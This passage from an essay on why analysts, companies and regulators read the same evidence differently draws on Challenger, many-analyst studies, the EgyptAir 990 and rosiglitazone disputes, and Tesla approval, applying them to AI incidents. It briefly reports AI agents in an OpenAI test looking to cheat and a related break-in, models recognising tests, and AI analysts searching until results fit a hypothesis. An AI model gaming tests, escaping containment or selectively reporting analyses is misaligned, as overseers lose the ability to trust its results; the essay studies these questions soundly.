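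Acemoglu and colleagues find that the effect of a small doubt depends on how readers treat extreme surprises. A small doubt leads to only a small disagreement if the probabilities readers give to surprising results fall off very quickly, as they do on a normal bell curve, but it can lead to a large one if they fall off slowly. Even then, the two readers may hold similar views for a long time before they grow apart. The result also assumes unlimited data, which no AI evaluator has. In practice, it suggests that a different kind of evidence, such as a direct check of whether the model recognises tests, may do more to settle a dispute than another thousand runs of the same test.

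### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about whether the space shuttle *Challenger* should launch the next morning. They were at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, and at two NASA centres, one of them responsible for the boosters' design. NASA was Thiokol's customer rather than its regulator, and Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait. The forecast for launch time was 31°F (about −1°C), and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (about 12°C). The engineers worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. *Challenger* launched on schedule, gas leaked through a joint, and all seven people on board died.

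The participants in the main call had the same charts, because Thiokol had faxed them to NASA. The senior NASA officials responsible for the launch knew much less. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that they did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed that recommendation. Even people on the same call could disagree about what they had heard. After a shorter call earlier that evening, one NASA manager thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while another thought it was only raising questions. The second manager decided not to pass the matter to the next level.

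The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley described the main discussion in a 1989 article, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. Cherry reprints its introduction in *Challenger*. They wrote that a plot of seven earlier flights with heat damage to the O-rings in the relevant joints was important in the discussion. The flight at 53°F had three damaged O-rings, a flight at 75°F had two, and the flights at temperatures in between had one each. The points formed a U shape, and participants concluded that the flight history showed no effect of temperature.

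The flights without damage were highly informative about the effect of temperature, but the plot left them out because people felt they were irrelevant to it. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* lists temperatures and damage for all 23 earlier flights with usable records. All four flights below 65°F had damage in these joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights were a random selection from the 23, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 250. This figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

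This part of the dispute was not a real divergence, because leaving out those flights was an error that both sides could have corrected that evening from records they already had. They also had physical evidence from Thiokol's laboratory tests. The Rogers Commission reports that an O-ring kept contact with the metal around it at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it when the test ended after ten minutes.

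NASA's managers had some reason to question the engineers' case. The damage at 75°F showed that cold was not the only cause. A year earlier, after the flight at 53°F, Thiokol itself had told NASA that cold made gas more likely to leak past an O-ring but that the risk was "acceptable". NASA officials later said they had rejected the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

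Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. In their fax to NASA, they called the temperature data inconclusive but also said that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seal. The managers and engineers therefore agreed about much of the mechanism. They disagreed about what to do while the evidence was incomplete, and the answer depended on who had the burden of proof.

NASA normally required contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready, so the burden of proof was on those who wanted to fly. That evening, the burden shifted to those who wanted to wait. Thiokol later acknowledged that its engineers could not prove that launching below 53°F was unsafe.

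A burden of proof works like a decision threshold. Suppose "prove it is unsafe" means delaying only if the chance of disaster is above 95%, and "prove it is safe" means launching only if that chance is below 1%. Any estimate between 1% and 95% leads to a launch under the first rule and a delay under the second, even if everyone agrees about the evidence.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley tried to work out what the estimate should have been by fitting a statistical model to the 23 earlier flights, including those without damage. They found strong evidence that cold increased O-ring damage, and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Waiting until it was 60°F would have lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points. By the same reasoning as the threshold formula, waiting was justified if losing the shuttle and its crew would be more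 than about nine times as bad as the delay.

Probably no one in the discussion would have denied that. A difference in values therefore can't explain the decision to launch if the managers believed anything close to these figures. More likely, they thought the cold added far less danger, or they never made a numerical estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to this kind of risk analysis and quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything". Jeffrey's advice to report only probabilities doesn't help much when an organisation doesn't want them.

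The 13% figure is itself uncertain, and the people who calculated it already knew which part had failed. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) stresses that estimating the risk at 31°F requires extrapolating a long way from flights between 53°F and 81°F.

The National Academies' analysis shows that readers with no bias could still have disagreed about how likely a damaged backup O-ring was to fail. Each joint had a main O-ring and a backup. The committee used the earlier flights to estimate how often hot gas would damage both, but it could not use them to estimate the probability that a damaged backup would fail, because no backup ever had. If that probability was 5%, the committee's formula gives about a 2% chance of losing a joint on the mission. If it was 25%, the chance is about 11%, although the committee's 90% interval for that case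 runs from 1% to 12%. If a damaged backup was certain to fail, the chance is 39%. The committee offered these figures only to illustrate its method.

People at NASA and Thiokol had already disagreed about the backup. Managers at both thought of it as real protection because it had held on flights where the main O-ring failed, but NASA officially classified the joint as having no backup. In April 1985, a main O-ring in a different type of joint failed to seal at all, and the backup held but was damaged by heat. That July, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that if the same thing happened in one of the joints under discussion, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint survived. A contained failure had reassured the managers but alarmed Boisjoly, much as the contained breakdown reassured supporters of nuclear power and alarmed its opponents.

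Testing damaged backup O-rings on the ground at 31°F would have been more informative than more successful flights of the same kind, because it would have measured the probability their estimates depended on most. More flights would not have settled the disagreement quickly, since the managers would have seen each success as further proof that the backup was sound, and the engineer would have seen it as another lucky escape.

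## How much do role and financial interest change the reading?

Researchers with nothing to gain from either answer also get different results from the same data, sometimes opposite ones. Interest can explain only disagreement beyond this ordinary spread, so judging its effect requires knowing how large the spread is. This applies when an AI company calls an incident minor or an authority calls it grave, just as it does to the decision Morton Thiokol's managers, who had a customer to keep, made on the eve of the *Challenger* launch.

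### Researchers with little at stake

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 soccer players and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players than for light-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

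The teams' results differed because they had many choices in how to analyze the data, such as whether to adjust for a player's position or league. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of adjustments. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences. Still, they disagreed less than the range of results suggests, mostly about how large the effect was and whether the data established it. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* points out that no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

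A brain-imaging project that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020 shows how a yes-or-no question can exaggerate a disagreement. Seventy teams analysed the same scans to answer nine questions about whether a particular brain region was active, and each team processed the data differently, according to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*. They disagreed a great deal on most of the questions. But many of their brain maps were strongly alike before they applied a cutoff for what counted as activity, a result that *Go Figure* stresses and that people who cite the project tend to leave out. Much of the disagreement appeared only when the teams turned a graded map into a yes or a no. An engineer and an inspector who disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold might likewise find that they nearly agree if they compared their estimates.

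The third large project produced results that pointed in opposite directions. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. To remove the usual incentive to find something striking, they promised authorship to everyone who finished, whatever the result. Just over half of the 1,253 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 verdicts, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it. There were more verdicts than teams because some teams gave one for each of two measures of immigration.

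Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions the teams made, along with the teams' skills and beliefs, but still could not explain 95.2% of the variation in the estimates. The teams also interpreted their numbers differently. The share of a team's results that supported its verdict accounted for only about a third of the variation in verdicts.

Some of this spread came from the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had two main measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing, so they were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, replied that they had meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are fair and apply to AI. "Is this model safe to release?"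 is at least as vague as the immigration question, so two readers of a safety record may be answering different questions without noticing.

### Did the researchers' politics matter?

Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' views on immigration and the results they reported. But when Breznau later reanalysed the same data with the economist George Borjas, they concluded that teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it increases support for social programmes, while teams against it tended to find the reverse (Borjas and Breznau, 2026, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*).

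Their explanation for the earlier result is good. The first analysis compared teams with different politics while holding their statistical choices constant. If politics affects results through those choices, holding them constant hides the effect. A study of whether rich parents help their children get into university would have the same problem if it compared only children who had the same tutors.

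The effect is hard to see in the raw data, though, where the two camps' average estimates differed by only 0.033 on the study's scale. The gap grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' experience, team size and, above all, academic discipline. That is a large gap, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argued that the adjustment had created the effect. They said Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. This can happen when a team is the only one in its category, because the analysis has no other team in that category to compare it with. When they changed the coding, the effect was no longer significant. A blog post,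 *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes their wider check, in which 81 of 84 versions of the analysis showed no significant effect; the exceptions were the original and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that their conclusions needed no correction.

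Two pairs of researchers disagree about whether the same dataset shows that researchers' politics affect how they interpret data. Auspurg and Brüderl seem to have the stronger case so far, because a gap that is small in the raw data and depends on one way of grouping disciplines is weak evidence. But their criticism doesn't rule out an effect, since a moderate one would be easy to miss with 71 teams, few of them opposed to immigration.

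### AI agents with assigned beliefs

Human researchers with different politics also tend to differ in training, discipline and much else, so the effect of their politics is hard to isolate. With AI agents, an experimenter can change only the stated belief, and the agents are cheap enough to run by the hundred.

Agents disagree even without such instructions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two runs of an AI data analysis with identical settings can give different results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about the market for one American investment fund. Their estimates of the yearly change in trading volume varied widely, and the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation. The agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams did in a similar project. Written criticism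 from other agents hardly changed the spread. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, but largely because they copied the reports, so this agreement is not evidence that the shared answer is right.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including the one about immigration. Each agent read a short paragraph stating its view and was told to analyse the data rigorously and use its best judgement. It then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the hundred as its final result. On immigration, the two camps' results differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams. Because the human gap is disputed, the absolute figure is safer to rely on than the percentage. The camps still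 differed by 0.008 after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration could have no real connection with people's attitudes.

The agents' logs show how this happened, which the human studies could not. In the first round, the two camps got nearly the same results. The results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap widened further when each agent chose one final model. In one case, two agents found nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief accepted it as a finding. The other attributed it to differences between countries and set out to adjust for them. Both responses are defensible, and a careful analyst might well make the adjustment, but the second agent had more reason to look for a flaw because the result conflicted with its belief.

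A developer's staff could do the same with an incident log, even if every entry were true. They might rerun an alarming test five times to check for a fault in the setup, but accept a reassuring one the first time. An inspector might instead recheck the reassuring result and accept the alarming one.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that belief alone had a much weaker effect. They had AI agents run 4,946 analyses on three datasets, including the soccer data. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often they judged it supported. But when agents were encouraged to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis, their share of supportive verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than that of agents told it was implausible.

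The two experiments used different models and questions, so it is uncertain why their results differ. One likely reason is that Miao and colleagues required every agent to produce a hundred models and then pick one, which gave a belief many chances to affect the outcome. If so, a reader's expectations should matter most when the record is large and the reader decides where to look, as with the Hugging Face transcripts. METR searched those transcripts with AI assistants, and a line in an assistant's instructions about what the investigators expected could have affected what it found. Because prompts can have this effect, Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the ones they give to AI analysts.

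Reviewers had trouble spotting the effect afterwards. Miao and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and it found no major error in 137 of 160. It passed analyses from the two camps at similar rates. Human experts, by majority vote, passed 31 of a sample of 40, though they often disagreed with one another. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that could read the whole transcript. It rejected 57% of the analyses by agents encouraged to keep searching for support, compared with 21% of those by agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because an agent openly told to hunt for a result is easier to catch. But a system card is more like the summary than the transcript, so a regulator who has only the card can check whether the reported analysis is sound but can't tell how many others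 the company tried.

Miao and colleagues suggest measuring this selection by how extreme a reported result is among all the results that reasonable analyses could have produced. They used agents to map that range for the immigration question, and 13.5% of the human results fell in its most extreme 5%. This suggests selective reporting, but part of the excess may come from using agents to set the range. If they tried a narrower range of methods than people do, as Gao and Xiao found agents did in finance, some ordinary human analyses would look extreme.

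### Readers assigned to a side

Interests are distinct from beliefs, and the best evidence on interests comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to opposing sides and give both sides the same file.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment based on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the injured party was claiming $100,000. Business students read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, half of them as the plaintiff and half as the defendant. They then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Good guesses earned them money or course credit, which gave them a reason to be honest. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both sides lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took. The experiment therefore measured both how people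 read the file and how much money their reading cost them.

In earlier experiments with this case, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice the defendants'. In the 1997 experiment, the plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than the defendants in the pairs who received no special instructions. The judge had awarded $30,560, so the gap was about 70% of the sum they were trying to predict. The gap was larger among pairs who failed to settle, averaging $41,800, compared with $6,562 among those who reached an agreement.

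The previous section's explanations for honest disagreement don't apply here, because the students had the same file and the same question and were assigned sides at random. Their side gave them no information about the judge. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from that of the money, because plaintiffs gained from a higher payment and defendants from a lower one. Some of the effect may come from having a side to argue. In a 1954 study that Babcock and colleagues describe, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than students from the other university did, although they had nothing to gain from the count.

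*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which people give more weight to the parts of a file that help them. If this is right, it matters when readers learn which side they are on. Someone who forms a view of an incident log before joining either side has less opportunity to be selective than someone who first reads it as the company's lawyer.

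Babcock and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case after reading the file. The gap between their guesses was $4,676, compared with $21,783 for the other pairs, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. Telling people about the bias had not worked in an earlier experiment. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

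This result also bears on the 1979 death penalty experiment. Jern and colleagues showed that the two camps in that experiment could have moved apart rationally. But in a 1984 follow-up, which Babcock and colleagues cite, Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to "consider the opposite", and the bias disappeared. The instruction contained no new evidence about the death penalty, so it should have made no difference if people had already weighed everything they knew. It seems more likely that some of them had not thought hard about the other side until asked. A defender of the rational account could reply that thinking takes effort and nobody can consider everything. That is true, but considering the opposite takes little effort, so a reader who refuses to do it has less of an excuse.

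The lawsuit experiment calls for caution. It had only 49 pairs, all students, and some may have moderated their guesses because they could tell what the researchers hoped to see. It also measured how closely the two sides agreed, not whether they were right. Babcock and colleagues argue that experience offers little protection, citing signs of the same bias in seasoned trial lawyers and teachers' contract negotiators. A lawyer who loses can blame the judges, so she would have to lose many cases before she blamed her own judgement.

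### From the experiments to companies and authorities

None of these studies tested AI developers or regulators. The $21,783 gap shows that being randomly assigned a side can strongly affect how people read a file, but it doesn't measure how much OpenAI's interests affected its reading of the Hugging Face logs.

One further obstacle is that people may choose to work for a developer partly because they already think its models are safe enough to build, so they may have been optimistic before it paid them. Another is that they learn things on the job that an inspector may not know. The students in the lawsuit had no such knowledge. If one of them had secretly talked to the judge, a difference in their guesses would not have been a sign of bias.

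A single reading is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that nobody needed to stop the test that later led to the break-in. That advice suits a company that wanted to finish its test, but the 29 research teams in the soccer study also reached widely different conclusions, and they had no test to finish. OpenAI's readings also sometimes go against its own interests. It states in its report that the agents were looking to cheat, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

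A series of readings is more informative than a single one, because honest differences between analysts should go both ways. If a company classified ten ambiguous incidents and was equally likely to choose the milder or the harsher reading each time, it would choose the milder one all ten times with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Ordinary variation would therefore be a poor explanation for ten mild readings, but the company could still have chosen them because it knew more than its critics. To tell whether financial interest or inside knowledge explained the choices, someone would have to find out later how serious the incidents were. If the company did know more, most of its mild readings should prove correct. Inside knowledge would be a weak defence if they proved wrong about as often as an outsider's guesses, or more often.

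Researchers could run the same test on regulators, who have interests even though they have no profits to protect. Babcock and Loewenstein's review covers a Pennsylvania study that found self-serving judgements of fairness in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards, which are also public bodies.

A regulator's interests are harder to predict than a company's. An official who fears blame for a missed disaster has a reason to treat a doubtful log as serious, while one who approved the model last year has a reason to treat it as minor, because a serious reading would make the approval look careless. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may press for a mild reading, then want a harsh one if the incident reaches the newspapers. If the law lets a regulator demand documents only after a "serious incident", a broad reading of that term gives it more power but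 also brings more reports, which an understaffed office may not want. These interests are reasons to expect some bias, but they don't establish its size or direction.

The lawsuit experiment suggests an exercise that would take both sides little effort. Before publishing their conclusions, the company could write the best case that the incident was serious, and the authority could write the best case that it was not. But the students had to settle or lose money, whereas a company facing a fine might be reluctant to put the case against itself in writing.

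## How have authorities and manufacturers split over the same crash, drug and vehicle data?

After an AI incident, outsiders often can't tell whether a company and an authority disagree about the facts, the cause or the right response. Some disputes in aviation, medicine and road transport are easier to analyze because both sides explained their reasoning in public.

### EgyptAir 990

On October 31, 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. Because the crash happened in international waters, Egypt, as the aircraft's home country, had the right to investigate it. Egypt asked the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to do so instead, but later published its own report.

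Egyptian and American investigators had nearly the same record. According to the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident*, the Egyptian investigators had access to the data the NTSB collected and took many of their facts from its files. They did not get some radar calibration and test data they wanted, and they complained that the NTSB often ignored their input. Neither side had a direct record of what the pilots did with the controls. The flight data recorder stored the position of the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, but not how hard anyone pushed or pulled.

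The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) gives this sequence, in local time:

- 1:48:18. The cockpit door opens as the captain leaves for the toilet. The relief first officer, Gamil El Batouty, is in the co-pilot's seat.
- 1:48:40. He says quietly, "I rely on God". He repeats this ten times over the next minute and a half.
- 1:49:45. Someone disconnects the autopilot by hand.
- 1:49:53. The throttles move to idle. A second later the elevators move sharply nose-down, and the dive begins.
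- 1:50:06. The captain is back, asking, "What's happening?"
- 1:50:21. The left and right elevators start to move in opposite directions. Within two seconds, the levers that supply fuel to the engines move to the off position.
- 1:50:31. The captain begins repeating, "Pull with me".
- 1:50:38. Both recorders have stopped, because the engines no longer supply power.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the relief first officer's "flight control inputs" but could not determine his reason for them. The Egyptian investigators concluded that the evidence was too weak to name a single cause. They added that nothing showed he had dived the aircraft deliberately, and they called a mechanical defect "a plausible and likely cause".

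The real disagreement was about what moved the elevators when the dive began. The Egyptian investigators also spent much effort refuting a deliberate crash, including with a psychiatrist's assessment of the relief first officer, but the NTSB had reached no conclusion about intent. The relief first officer could have pushed the nose down for an unknown reason. The Egyptian investigators themselves kept open the possibility that he was avoiding another object in the sky, and in that case the NTSB's probable cause would still be literally true.

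The NTSB reached its conclusion largely by ruling out other causes. It examined four possible failures of the elevator system in depth and found that none would have produced the recorded movements. It also found in simulations that a pilot could have recovered from any of them. It then noted that the relief first officer didn't call for help, show alarm or try to pull out of the dive. When the captain asked him to pull with him, the captain's voice was about 65% higher in pitch than in routine flight, while the relief first officer's voice showed no significant increase in stress.

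The Egyptian investigators proposed instead that two of the hydraulic actuators that move the right elevator had jammed. They said this fitted all the recorded data, and that the cockpit had no warning light for it. Their physical evidence was sheared rivets in two of the right elevator's linkages and a sheared pin inside one of its actuators. They argued that hitting the water could not have caused the actuator damage. But they conceded that nobody could confirm a double failure, as Learmount reported in *Flight International*.

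The disagreement is clearest over the moment when the two elevators moved apart. The NTSB took this as a sign that the captain was pulling on the controls while the relief first officer was still pushing. When the throttles moved forward, the left elevator briefly eased down, as if the captain had taken one hand off the controls to reach for the throttles. The right elevator dipped at the same time, as if the relief first officer's push had met less resistance.

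The Egyptian investigators calculated that such a split would have rolled the aircraft unless the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, differed by 26 degrees to counter it. The recorder showed a difference of about 6.5 degrees, much closer to the roughly 4.4 degrees expected if the right elevator had broken off. On this view, the recorder was storing the position of a part that was no longer there, and the two pilots never fought over the controls.

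The calculation is ingenious, but the Egyptian investigators called it approximate. They lacked detailed data on how a 767 responds to its controls, and the aircraft was flying close to the speed of sound, far faster than the available data covered. The elevators also began to split 27 seconds after the dive began, so losing one at that point can't explain why the dive began or who cut off the fuel. The fuel levers had moved about six seconds before the captain said "shut the engines" and the relief first officer answered "It's shut". The captain had also just asked in surprise whether the other man had shut the engines, so the exchange is weak evidence that they were working together. The NTSB's reading seems better supported.

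The two sides also disagreed about who was in the cockpit. Before the dive, the voice recorder picked up three unclear syllables that four Arabic-speaking investigators heard as something like "control it". The Egyptian investigators couldn't tell how many people were present and thought the later actions required at least three. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer was alone when the dive began, and found in tests that one pilot in the captain's seat could have moved both the throttles and the speedbrakes in the time available. Investigators first translated the relief first officer's repeated phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell, and later corrected it. Egyptian officials explained that people often say it when starting an ordinary task. The NTSB used the corrected version and relied on how calmly he repeated it rather than on its meaning.

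Egypt had a fairer complaint about the standard of proof. It pointed out that the NTSB had spent more than four years on a Boeing 737 crash near Pittsburgh, even though the suspect rudder valve showed no physical sign of a jam. Learmount reported that Egypt wanted "the same level of examination and analysis" for the 767. The NTSB looked for the most probable cause, while the Egyptian investigators held that a report should not name a cause without conclusive evidence. This resembles the argument over the burden of proof before the *Challenger* launch. But the Egyptian investigators broke their own standard by calling a mechanical defect "likely".

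Each country's conclusion favored its own interests, since the Egyptian state owned the airline and Boeing is American. That alone is weak evidence of bias, and the Pittsburgh case is evidence against bias on the American side, because the NTSB had blamed a Boeing design there.

Egypt and the NTSB never resolved their dispute. Egypt published its findings within days of the NTSB's in March 2002 and called for a new investigation, according to VOA. The NTSB attached Egypt's response to its own report. Learmount wrote that the two sides agreed only on the path the aircraft flew, and that they would never settle their differences.

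The NTSB had already taken part in a similar dispute over SilkAir Flight 185, a Boeing 737 that crashed into a river in Sumatra in December 1997, killing 104 people. Investigators had much less data in that case, because the voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the dive and the data recorder shortly before it. Indonesia led the investigation and reported in 2000 that it could not determine the cause. The NTSB disagreed in its official comments, saying the evidence was consistent with intentional action by a pilot and not with a mechanical failure. They disagreed partly about why the voice recorder had stopped. The NTSB thought a pilot had probably cut its power, while the Indonesian investigators found no proof of that. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury instead blamed a faulty rudder valve and ordered the valve's maker to pay three of the families. US law bars NTSB reports as evidence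 in such lawsuits, so the jury's decision was not a judgement on the NTSB's reasoning.

### Rosiglitazone and the RECORD trial

Rosiglitazone, which the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In May 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, an analysis of 42 trials, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the results came from a public register that GSK had set up after a legal settlement with New York State over another drug. Nissen and Wolski had only the totals for each trial, while GSK had records for individual patients, including when each event occurred.

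Nissen and Wolski reported a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack with rosiglitazone (95% confidence interval, 3% to 98%), although the raw totals make the drug look slightly protective. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,565 patients on the drug (0.55%) and 72 among 12,282 patients in the comparison groups (0.59%).

They were right not to pool the raw totals. Many of the trials gave the drug to two or three times as many patients as they put in the comparison group, and those trials tended to have few heart attacks. Adding everyone together therefore fills the drug group with low-risk patients. Two invented trials show how this can reverse a result:

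| | Heart attacks with the drug | Heart attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 6 of 3,000 (0.2%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Long trial | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Both added together | 36 of 4,000 (0.9%) | 21 of 2,000 (1.05%) |

The drug raises the risk in each trial but seems to lower it in the combined totals. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Nissen and Wolski avoided it by comparing patients within each trial, then combining those comparisons.

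GSK replied that short trials designed to measure blood sugar were a poor guide to heart attack risk. Few patients in them had heart attacks, so small changes in method could affect the result, and other researchers soon showed that some standard methods gave a smaller increase in risk that was no longer statistically significant. The company preferred its long trials, especially RECORD, which it had designed to study the heart in 4,447 patients.

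But GSK's own statisticians had also pooled 42 trials, using individual patient records, and found a 31% increase in events caused by poor blood supply to the heart (1% to 70%). GSK gave this analysis to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2006. GSK and its critics therefore had similar numbers from the short trials, but disagreed about how much weight to give them relative to RECORD.

In July 2007, an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of these heart problems, then voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market. Most members thus agreed with Nissen and Wolski about the danger but didn't think it justified a ban. The FDA strengthened the drug's warnings.

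RECORD's final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2009, did not contradict Nissen and Wolski's pooled analysis on heart attacks, although they seemed to favour GSK. Over an average of five and a half years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone died of cardiovascular causes or went to hospital for them, compared with 323 on older diabetes drugs. The heart attack rate with rosiglitazone was 1.14 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63. As in the trial of AI help for laboratory beginners, the lack of a significant increase did not rule one out, and the interval included the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported.

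FDA staff disagreed about whether to trust the RECORD trial at all. Patients and their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. A committee without this information judged possible heart attacks, but it saw only the cases that trial staff sent it. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, examined case files and reported that the trial had left out apparent heart problems among patients on rosiglitazone, and that mistakes in handling cases tended to favour the drug. Other reviewers, including Ellis Unger, thought the trial still offered some reassurance, particularly about deaths, which are harder to overlook or misclassify than heart attacks.

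The advisory committee heard this argument in July 2010, and twelve of its 33 members voted to withdraw the drug. Ten voted to restrict its sale and strengthen the warnings, seven voted only to strengthen the warnings, three voted to change nothing, and one abstained.

On September 23, 2010, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced different decisions about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, based on much the same evidence. The FDA kept it on the market under tight restrictions. New patients could get it only if other drugs did not control their blood sugar and they could not or did not want to take pioglitazone, a related drug. The EMA recommended suspending sales.

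The FDA and the EMA both thought rosiglitazone probably carried a cardiovascular risk and that the RECORD trial did not remove the concern. They disagreed about whether further restrictions could reduce that risk. Europe already restricted the drug's use, and the EMA's committee could not identify any additional measure that would help. The FDA still had restrictions it could add, and it thought some patients with few alternatives should be able to accept the risk knowingly.

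The FDA also ordered GSK to have independent experts judge RECORD's events again. GSK paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute, a university research group, to do it. Duke's reviewers collected missing information, looked for events the trial had overlooked, and classified deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which drug a patient had taken. They classified the events under both the trial's original definitions and newer ones from the FDA.

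The reevaluation hardly changed the results. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey and colleagues, 2013) reported that the heart attack rate with rosiglitazone was 1.13 times the rate without it (0.80 to 1.59). For cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke together, the ratio was 0.95 under the original definitions and 0.97 under the new ones. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift most of its restrictions on the drug, and it removed the rest in 2015.

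Duke's review answered one of Marciniak's objections well. If the first committee's classifications had hidden a large danger, Duke's blinded reviewers should have found a noticeably worse result, and they didn't. But the reviewers could not recover a heart attack that no doctor had written down, and the doctors had still known who was taking the drug. Nissen continued to object to the trial for such reasons.

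The new interval still included the original finding of a 43% increase, so the FDA had not ruled that finding out when it reversed its decision. It judged that the remaining doubt no longer justified the restrictions, which was partly a choice about who had the burden of proof. Rosiglitazone did not return to the European market.

Authorities and manufacturers also did not always have the same data. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty in the United States to several charges, including failing to report certain safety data on rosiglitazone to the FDA between 2001 and 2007.

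### Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved it for use in the Netherlands. Article 39 of the EU's rules on vehicle approval allows this for new technology that doesn't fit existing requirements, if it is at least as safe. Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval, and a vote of all member states can extend it to the whole EU.

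RDW and the Swedish authorities may not have had the same record. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe and more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs. RDW compared FSD test cars with the newest Teslas driving without FSD, and says it checked how Tesla collected the data and reviewed the company's statistics. The public can't repeat this work. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

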